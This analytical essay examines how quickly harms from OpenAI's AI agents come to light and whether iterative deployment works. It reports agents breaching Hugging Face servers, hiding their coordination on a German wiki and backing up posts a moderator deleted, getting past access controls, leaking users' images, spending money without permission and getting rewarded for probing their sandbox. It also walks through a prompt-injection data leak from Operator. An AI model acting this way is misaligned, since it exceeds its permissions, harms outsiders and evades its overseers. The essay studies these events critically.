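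Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal system. Responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the system and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

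Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In a notice on 16 July, it attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Its investigators had first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the material because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators had to switch to a model they ran themselves.

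OpenAI read the notice and, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a separate alarm led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials from that set because the intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI (2026) published its statement on 21 July.

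Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion and four from Hugging Face's notice, and came about eight weeks after OpenAI's internal team saw the first signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI concedes that some "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders have not examined all of these events. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, not the signs in May and June.

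Hugging Face also had resources that ordinary users lack, including security staff, detailed logs and a direct line to OpenAI. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports an argument by Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that OpenAI was lucky the agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people. He was talking about the damage, but the point also applies to detection, because a household whose address had leaked would have had no records to compare with OpenAI's.

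OpenAI stresses that the models ran without the safeguards its customers get. It had switched some off to measure the most the models could do. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Stokel-Walker, called such testing "totally normal". OpenAI later found that its production safeguards would have flagged the work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and set-up it uses for Codex cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. A second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

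This is a strong reason not to infer from the intrusion that consumer agents often attack other companies. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which tested its safeguards on an incident it already understood. The safeguards are also less relevant to who notices harm. OpenAI owned the agents, the computers and the logs, and still needed a victim's help to learn what its agents had done.

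### The German wiki

Meanwhile, another group of OpenAI's agents was posting many messages on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used it to share answers to research tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so few people were there to notice.

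Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the posts as spam. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits, and they made backup copies when they saw the moderator deleting pages. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* puts the total at 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, although Willison's dates for the wiki span only about six weeks.

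The moderator noticed the harm within days but had no obvious way to know where it came from. Outside researchers linked it to OpenAI in late August, after the Hugging Face case prompted them to search the internet for stray agents. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the posters used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", that the traffic came largely from a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees later visited the site. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, three months after the moderator's first clean-up.

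OpenAI had known for weeks by then, according to two people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter. Four people described internal resistance to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on it. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents.

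Companies have some good reasons to delay an announcement, since an early one may be wrong and may expose weaknesses in other companies' systems before those companies can fix them. But in this case all four steps after the first failed for a time. A person had noticed the harm, yet the public learned of OpenAI's part in it only from researchers who had gone looking.

Reuters later reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, who had found agents using at least ten sites that those researchers had not found. OpenAI replied that its own review had so far found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

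### What OpenAI found in its logs

On 16 September, OpenAI published its first six reports of such cases under a voluntary policy, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader that checked the model's work did not consistently flag this.

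The delays varied widely between cases.

| Incident | Started | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew its agent was responsible | When the public learned of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | February 2025 | The user, within minutes | When the user told the company | February 2025 |
| Edits to the German wiki | 24 May 2026 | The site's moderator, who saw spam | Weeks before September 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
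| Test cryptocurrency spent | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, in September | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

By early July 2026, OpenAI's agents had already filled the wiki and taken the hospital data, but an OpenAI executive could still honestly have said that there was no known case of them harming outsiders. OpenAI found many of the cases only when the Hugging Face intrusion led it to search its records, so the earlier absence of known cases was mostly due to how little anyone had looked.

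Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI's internal agents had posted users' private images on image-hosting sites, through unlisted links. OpenAI had stored the images in anonymised form for training and did not say whether they showed real people. It has had most of them removed. The users had not employed the agents that leaked their data. The people affected could hardly have noticed the leak, and they would have had no reason to suspect an agent.

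Unlike these internal agents, consumer agents run with the production safeguards on, and most of their tasks have a user who cares about the result. However, the tasks are spread over a very large number of private accounts, and much of the damage would appear in records that OpenAI cannot see, held by banks, shops and email services. OpenAI intends its reporting policy to cover products in use as well as training and tests, but it does not appear to have published a search of its consumer agents' logs like the one it made of its internal agents' logs.

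OpenAI could also use such a search to estimate q. It could take a random sample of purchases, ask the buyers whether they had wanted them, and compare the answers with the complaints it had already received. If the sample contained 40 unwanted purchases and buyers had reported two of them, the reporting rate would be about 5 percent, or roughly one complaint for every 20 unwanted purchases. The estimate would cover only harms that buyers recognise when asked, so to measure hidden leaks, OpenAI would have to check what the agents had sent.

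## Whether the lessons came before the stakes rose

OpenAI argues that releasing agents in steps lets people learn about the risks while failures still do little harm. This works only if failures appear while the stakes are low, somebody notices them, and OpenAI makes changes in response before it widens the agents' permissions again. Otherwise the first users bear the risk of an early release, and later users gain little from it.

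### Cheap failures

Many failures appeared early. Operator bought the $31.43 eggs within weeks of its launch, when only a small group of subscribers could use it. On launch day, Willison (2025) predicted that outsiders would find new prompt injections that worked, and Rehberger soon did. Operator usually asked for approval before submitting a form, so Rehberger steered it to a page with a text box that sent its contents to a server as the agent typed. The agent had nothing to submit, so it never asked. The leaked email address came from a test account, so OpenAI learned about a gap in its confirmations with almost no harm to anyone.

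Willison was also nervous about Operator staying signed in to websites between sessions. Nine months later OpenAI released Atlas, whose agent works in a browser where people usually stay signed in. Atlas has a logged-out mode, but users have to choose it, so the default became riskier after his warning.

The worst failures of 2026 also began with low-stakes events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between the agents to 12 May, when one left a harmless note asking others for a missing file. The intrusion into Hugging Face began 60 days later, which left time to learn from the early signs.

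### From a failure to a change

OpenAI has made some changes very fast. During testing, it raised the recall of Operator's monitor from 79 to 99 percent in a day. It took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, and it did so before any known harm. The next version of Operator after the egg purchase paused before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has not said that the eggs were the reason, but early mistakes are supposed to lead to changes like this.

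The company handled its research agents' message board much worse. An internal team had seen the early signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know the board existed. Their repairs happened to erase its messages, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's training may have made the problem worse. The company later found that agents in one training run increasingly probed the systems around them, and Axios reports that some models earned rewards after using such methods.

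The episode is weak evidence about consumer agents, which run with more safeguards, but better evidence about whether the company acts on small warnings. Someone had noticed the failure, but the people who could have stopped it had not heard about it.

OpenAI applied the lessons to its next model, Astra, but only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It extended its monitoring of models' private reasoning to the kind of test where the trouble had started, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the original one, adding tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none.

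### Whether the next release waited

OpenAI fixed four of the six main outside attacks before it next widened its agents' permissions. But it released ChatGPT agent even though the agent did worse than its predecessor on two safety measures, one for fetching and leaking private data and the other for refusing high-stakes financial tasks. It also launched ChatGPT Work while Zenity's attacks on Atlas still had no fix. Nobody has traced serious harm to either decision, but whether an absence of observed harm justifies wider permissions is the point in dispute.

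ChatGPT Wallet is a better example of a cautious step. OpenAI started by having buyers check every purchase, rather than with the preset spending limits it plans for later. Whenever a buyer rejects a bad purchase, OpenAI has a chance to learn about the mistake before it costs the buyer money.

A limited first release teaches the most if it lasts longer than failures take to come to light. Suppose a hidden harm has the same chance of surfacing each day and takes 60 days on average. The chance that it surfaces within t days is then

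1 − e^(−t/60)

OpenAI extended Wallet to a second group of subscribers after 19 days. If harms take an average of 60 days to surface, only 27 percent of those from launch day would have surfaced by then. Dots stayed with their first users for 64 days, by which time 66 percent would have surfaced. The 60-day average is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since OpenAI took longer than that to discover that one of its own agents had spent test cryptocurrency without permission.

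### Published stopping thresholds

Whether OpenAI waits long enough would be easier to judge if the company had announced what would make it stop. Its main rules of this kind are in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger. A group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and top management can accept or reject its advice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, adds a faster rule for research systems.

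| Rule | What triggers it | What OpenAI says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Release limit at Operator's launch, January 2025 | A danger rating above "medium" after safeguards | Not release the model |
| "High" threshold, April 2025 | The model could significantly increase an existing danger | Hold the release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| "Critical" threshold, April 2025 | The model could create a new kind of danger | Halt development until it has specified safeguards for this level |
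| Failing safeguards, April 2025 | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected | Review whether they are sufficient |
| Monitoring rule, August 2026 | A top-priority alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | Pause the activity |

These rules would hardly ever stop a shopping agent. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $100 billion in damage would take more than 800 million fraudulent purchases of $120 each. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst dangers get enough attention, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. However, it does not appear to have published any error rate, attack success rate or number of incidents for those lesser harms that would make it stop or reverse the widening of an agent's permissions.

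The framework can still affect an agent whose abilities might cross one of the thresholds, which is why ChatGPT agent launched with extra safeguards against biological misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI does not rely on a clean record for extreme dangers. Its Preparedness Framework says in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". An agent's bank transfer is far less dangerous than a new pathogen, but the same reasoning applies, because a record of approved purchases doesn't show what happens when an agent can empty an account.

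OpenAI has also moved its thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed the release of "high risk" models if OpenAI took suitable precautions. OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To loosen its requirements in this way, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the commentary objected that OpenAI had not stated how certain it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

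### What the 2026 incidents delayed

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman pressed in Washington for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model in late July 2026, days after the intrusion became public. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment.

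OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI gave both the intrusion and Astra's abilities as reasons for the slowdown, so it is hard to tell what the intrusion alone would have changed. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the intrusion.

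The delay shows that a threshold set in advance can slow a release, even an expensive one. But the 2025 text called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for this level, and OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it. Some Astra training continued under stricter security while much other work stayed paused. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this met the original rule.

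In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a reason much closer to everyday agents. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) explains that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reports that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. A persistent shopping agent that can't find the right shoes at the user's usual shop might order them from an unknown seller.

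This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop when it finds a fault, without waiting for a user to be harmed. Outside pressure may have contributed, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also does not appear to have published the standard that the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't check whether later models meet it.

All these delays applied to models and training runs. OpenAI does not appear to have postponed, narrowed or reversed any consumer agent's permissions because of the incidents. It announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The next day it launched dots, which run on the earlier Astra. The August slowdown may have delayed dots too, since they depend on that model, but OpenAI has not said so.

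### Why a quiet start says little about thieves

Even if OpenAI learned everything it could from its early failures, it might still learn little about theft, because thieves put in more effort when there is more to steal. OpenAI observed that Atlas becomes a "higher-value target" as it helps people get more done.

Suppose it costs a thief c dollars to develop an attack that reaches m agents, succeeds against a share p of them and earns v dollars each time. The attack pays if

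m × p × v > c

Suppose the attack costs $50,000 and succeeds 2 percent of the time. If it can reach 10,000 agents and take $20 from each victim, it brings in $4,000, too little to be worth attempting. If it can reach a million agents that are each allowed to spend $120, it brings in $2.4 million. If OpenAI then makes its agents ten times as resistant, the attack still brings in $240,000.

In this example the agents are just as easy to fool in the quiet period as in the dangerous one, so the quiet period shows only that theft did not yet pay. Low stakes limit the losses from each failure, but they also keep away the thieves who would expose the most expensive failures. Iterative deployment can therefore reveal a lot about wrong sizes and mistyped addresses but much less about crime.

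Security researchers partly fill the gap because they work for different rewards, such as bounties, publicity and customers for their firms. They attacked Atlas within days of its launch. But they rarely carry out every step a criminal would need, such as reaching thousands of real victims and turning stolen goods into money.

OpenAI can also train automated attackers to stand in for the human attackers who haven't yet appeared. It chose reinforcement learning for its automated attacker partly because the method resembles how human attackers try a strategy, see what happens and adapt. Such an attacker can be used before the stakes are high enough to attract real ones, and OpenAI reports finding new kinds of attack before they appeared in real use. Its main weakness is that it searches only where OpenAI directs it. The automated attacker that failed against dots worked by email, while human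 testers found problems elsewhere.

This reply also weakens the case for learning from public releases. If OpenAI can learn the lessons about theft from trained attackers, it can learn them before any user is at risk.

Other lessons require users, as OpenAI expected when it launched Operator. Testing with an automated attacker can't show how many buyers approve a purchase without reading the screen, or what people will ask an agent to do after they have trusted it for six months.

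Waiting also deprives people of a useful product and costs the company money. OpenAI says that its August pause held up research at great cost, and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also expects other models, including openly available ones, to match its own models' hacking abilities soon. A company that waited two years might therefore release its first agent when users are still inexperienced and criminals are better equipped.

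These drawbacks are a good reason to take small steps early but a weaker reason to take large ones, because an agent with a low spending limit and an approval screen already gives users much of the benefit and lets OpenAI learn many of the lessons.

### Normalization of deviance

An organisation can also learn the wrong lesson from small failures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but from the second shuttle flight onwards it sometimes did. Engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think the seals would still hold, and came to accept such damage as normal.

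The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. She found that NASA's staff had mostly followed their own rules. Each safe return made it easier to treat a departure from the design as an acceptable risk.

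The flight record did contain a warning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, which by themselves showed no clear link to temperature. They needed to compare those flights with the undamaged ones, just as OpenAI needs to compare rejected purchases with all the purchases its agents propose.

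In December 2025 Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He argued that companies increasingly treat language model output as dependable even though attackers can manipulate it, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison took up the argument and is especially worried about developers who let coding agents act without approval. He fears that repeatedly doing this without consequences is leading them towards their own Challenger disaster.

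Parts of OpenAI's record fit this comparison. The company launched dots with known vulnerabilities because it judged them hard to exploit, much as NASA flew with damaged seals because its engineers judged the margin sufficient. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm about the research agents and let the test continue.

The response to the July outage fits less well, since the responders could not have grown used to a message board they didn't know about. It is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people making decisions.

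The comparison with Challenger also has limits. A failed seal could kill a whole crew, whereas a buyer can usually return a mistaken purchase. OpenAI retrains its models against the attacks that beat them, and its measured attack success rates have fallen. It also tells users that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In one respect, though, agents are worse off than the shuttle, because attackers, unlike cold weather, search for weaknesses and tell others about them.

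NASA's engineers also had a design standard, so Vaughan could trace how far they had moved from it. OpenAI does not appear to have published an acceptable rate of wrong purchases or leaked addresses. Without a published rate, outsiders can't tell whether the company has become more tolerant of these errors.

### Stating the evidence in advance

A safety case could supply such a standard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If OpenAI wrote one before widening a permission, readers could see what the company was claiming and what would prove it wrong. The FAA does something similar when it sets the engine shutdown rate an aircraft must meet before flying a longer route.

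The table sketches a safety case for a dot that may buy shoes for up to $120 without approval. The numbers are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence needed first | Finding that would bring back the approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely proposes the wrong item | 3,000 carefully checked purchases without an error, which supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 | An error rate clearly above 1 in 1,000 |
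| Hostile content rarely redirects a purchase | New attacks by people and trained attackers on the complete product, with the approval screen off | One attack succeeds against several users |
| Each failure costs little | A spending limit that the agent cannot change | A way around the limit |
| OpenAI would notice failures | Interviews with a random sample of buyers, compared with complaints received | Most unwanted purchases go unreported |

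OpenAI already uses some of these elements for extreme risks. Under the Preparedness Framework, its staff work out how a severe harm could happen, choose safeguards, and set a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover training, not the permissions of finished products.

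OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is a serious problem for a frontier training run, but it matters less for an agent's purchase under a fixed spending limit, where the possible loss is small and OpenAI can count the errors.

A safety case can also miss dangers its writers have not imagined. If OpenAI had promised that Atlas would never press Amazon's final purchase button by itself, the promise would have held in Zenity's demonstration even though the order went through. The case's claims therefore have to be about outcomes, such as money spent without permission, rather than about which button an agent presses. Published thresholds can also become targets. A developer under pressure to launch may train its agent until it passes the agreed test,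 so the case would need to include tests against attacks the developer has not seen.

Some of the evidence can come only from real use, so requiring all of it before any release would permanently block the first one. Developers can instead write a case for a small trial with an approval screen, then use the results in the case for removing the screen. This is still iterative deployment, but the company commits beforehand to what the trial must show.

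The hardest objection to answer is that a company can write a safety case to justify what it already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe anyway.

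Independent assessors would reduce this danger. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If OpenAI also gave them its records of rejected purchases and complaints, they could check the case for a new agent permission against evidence the public cannot see.
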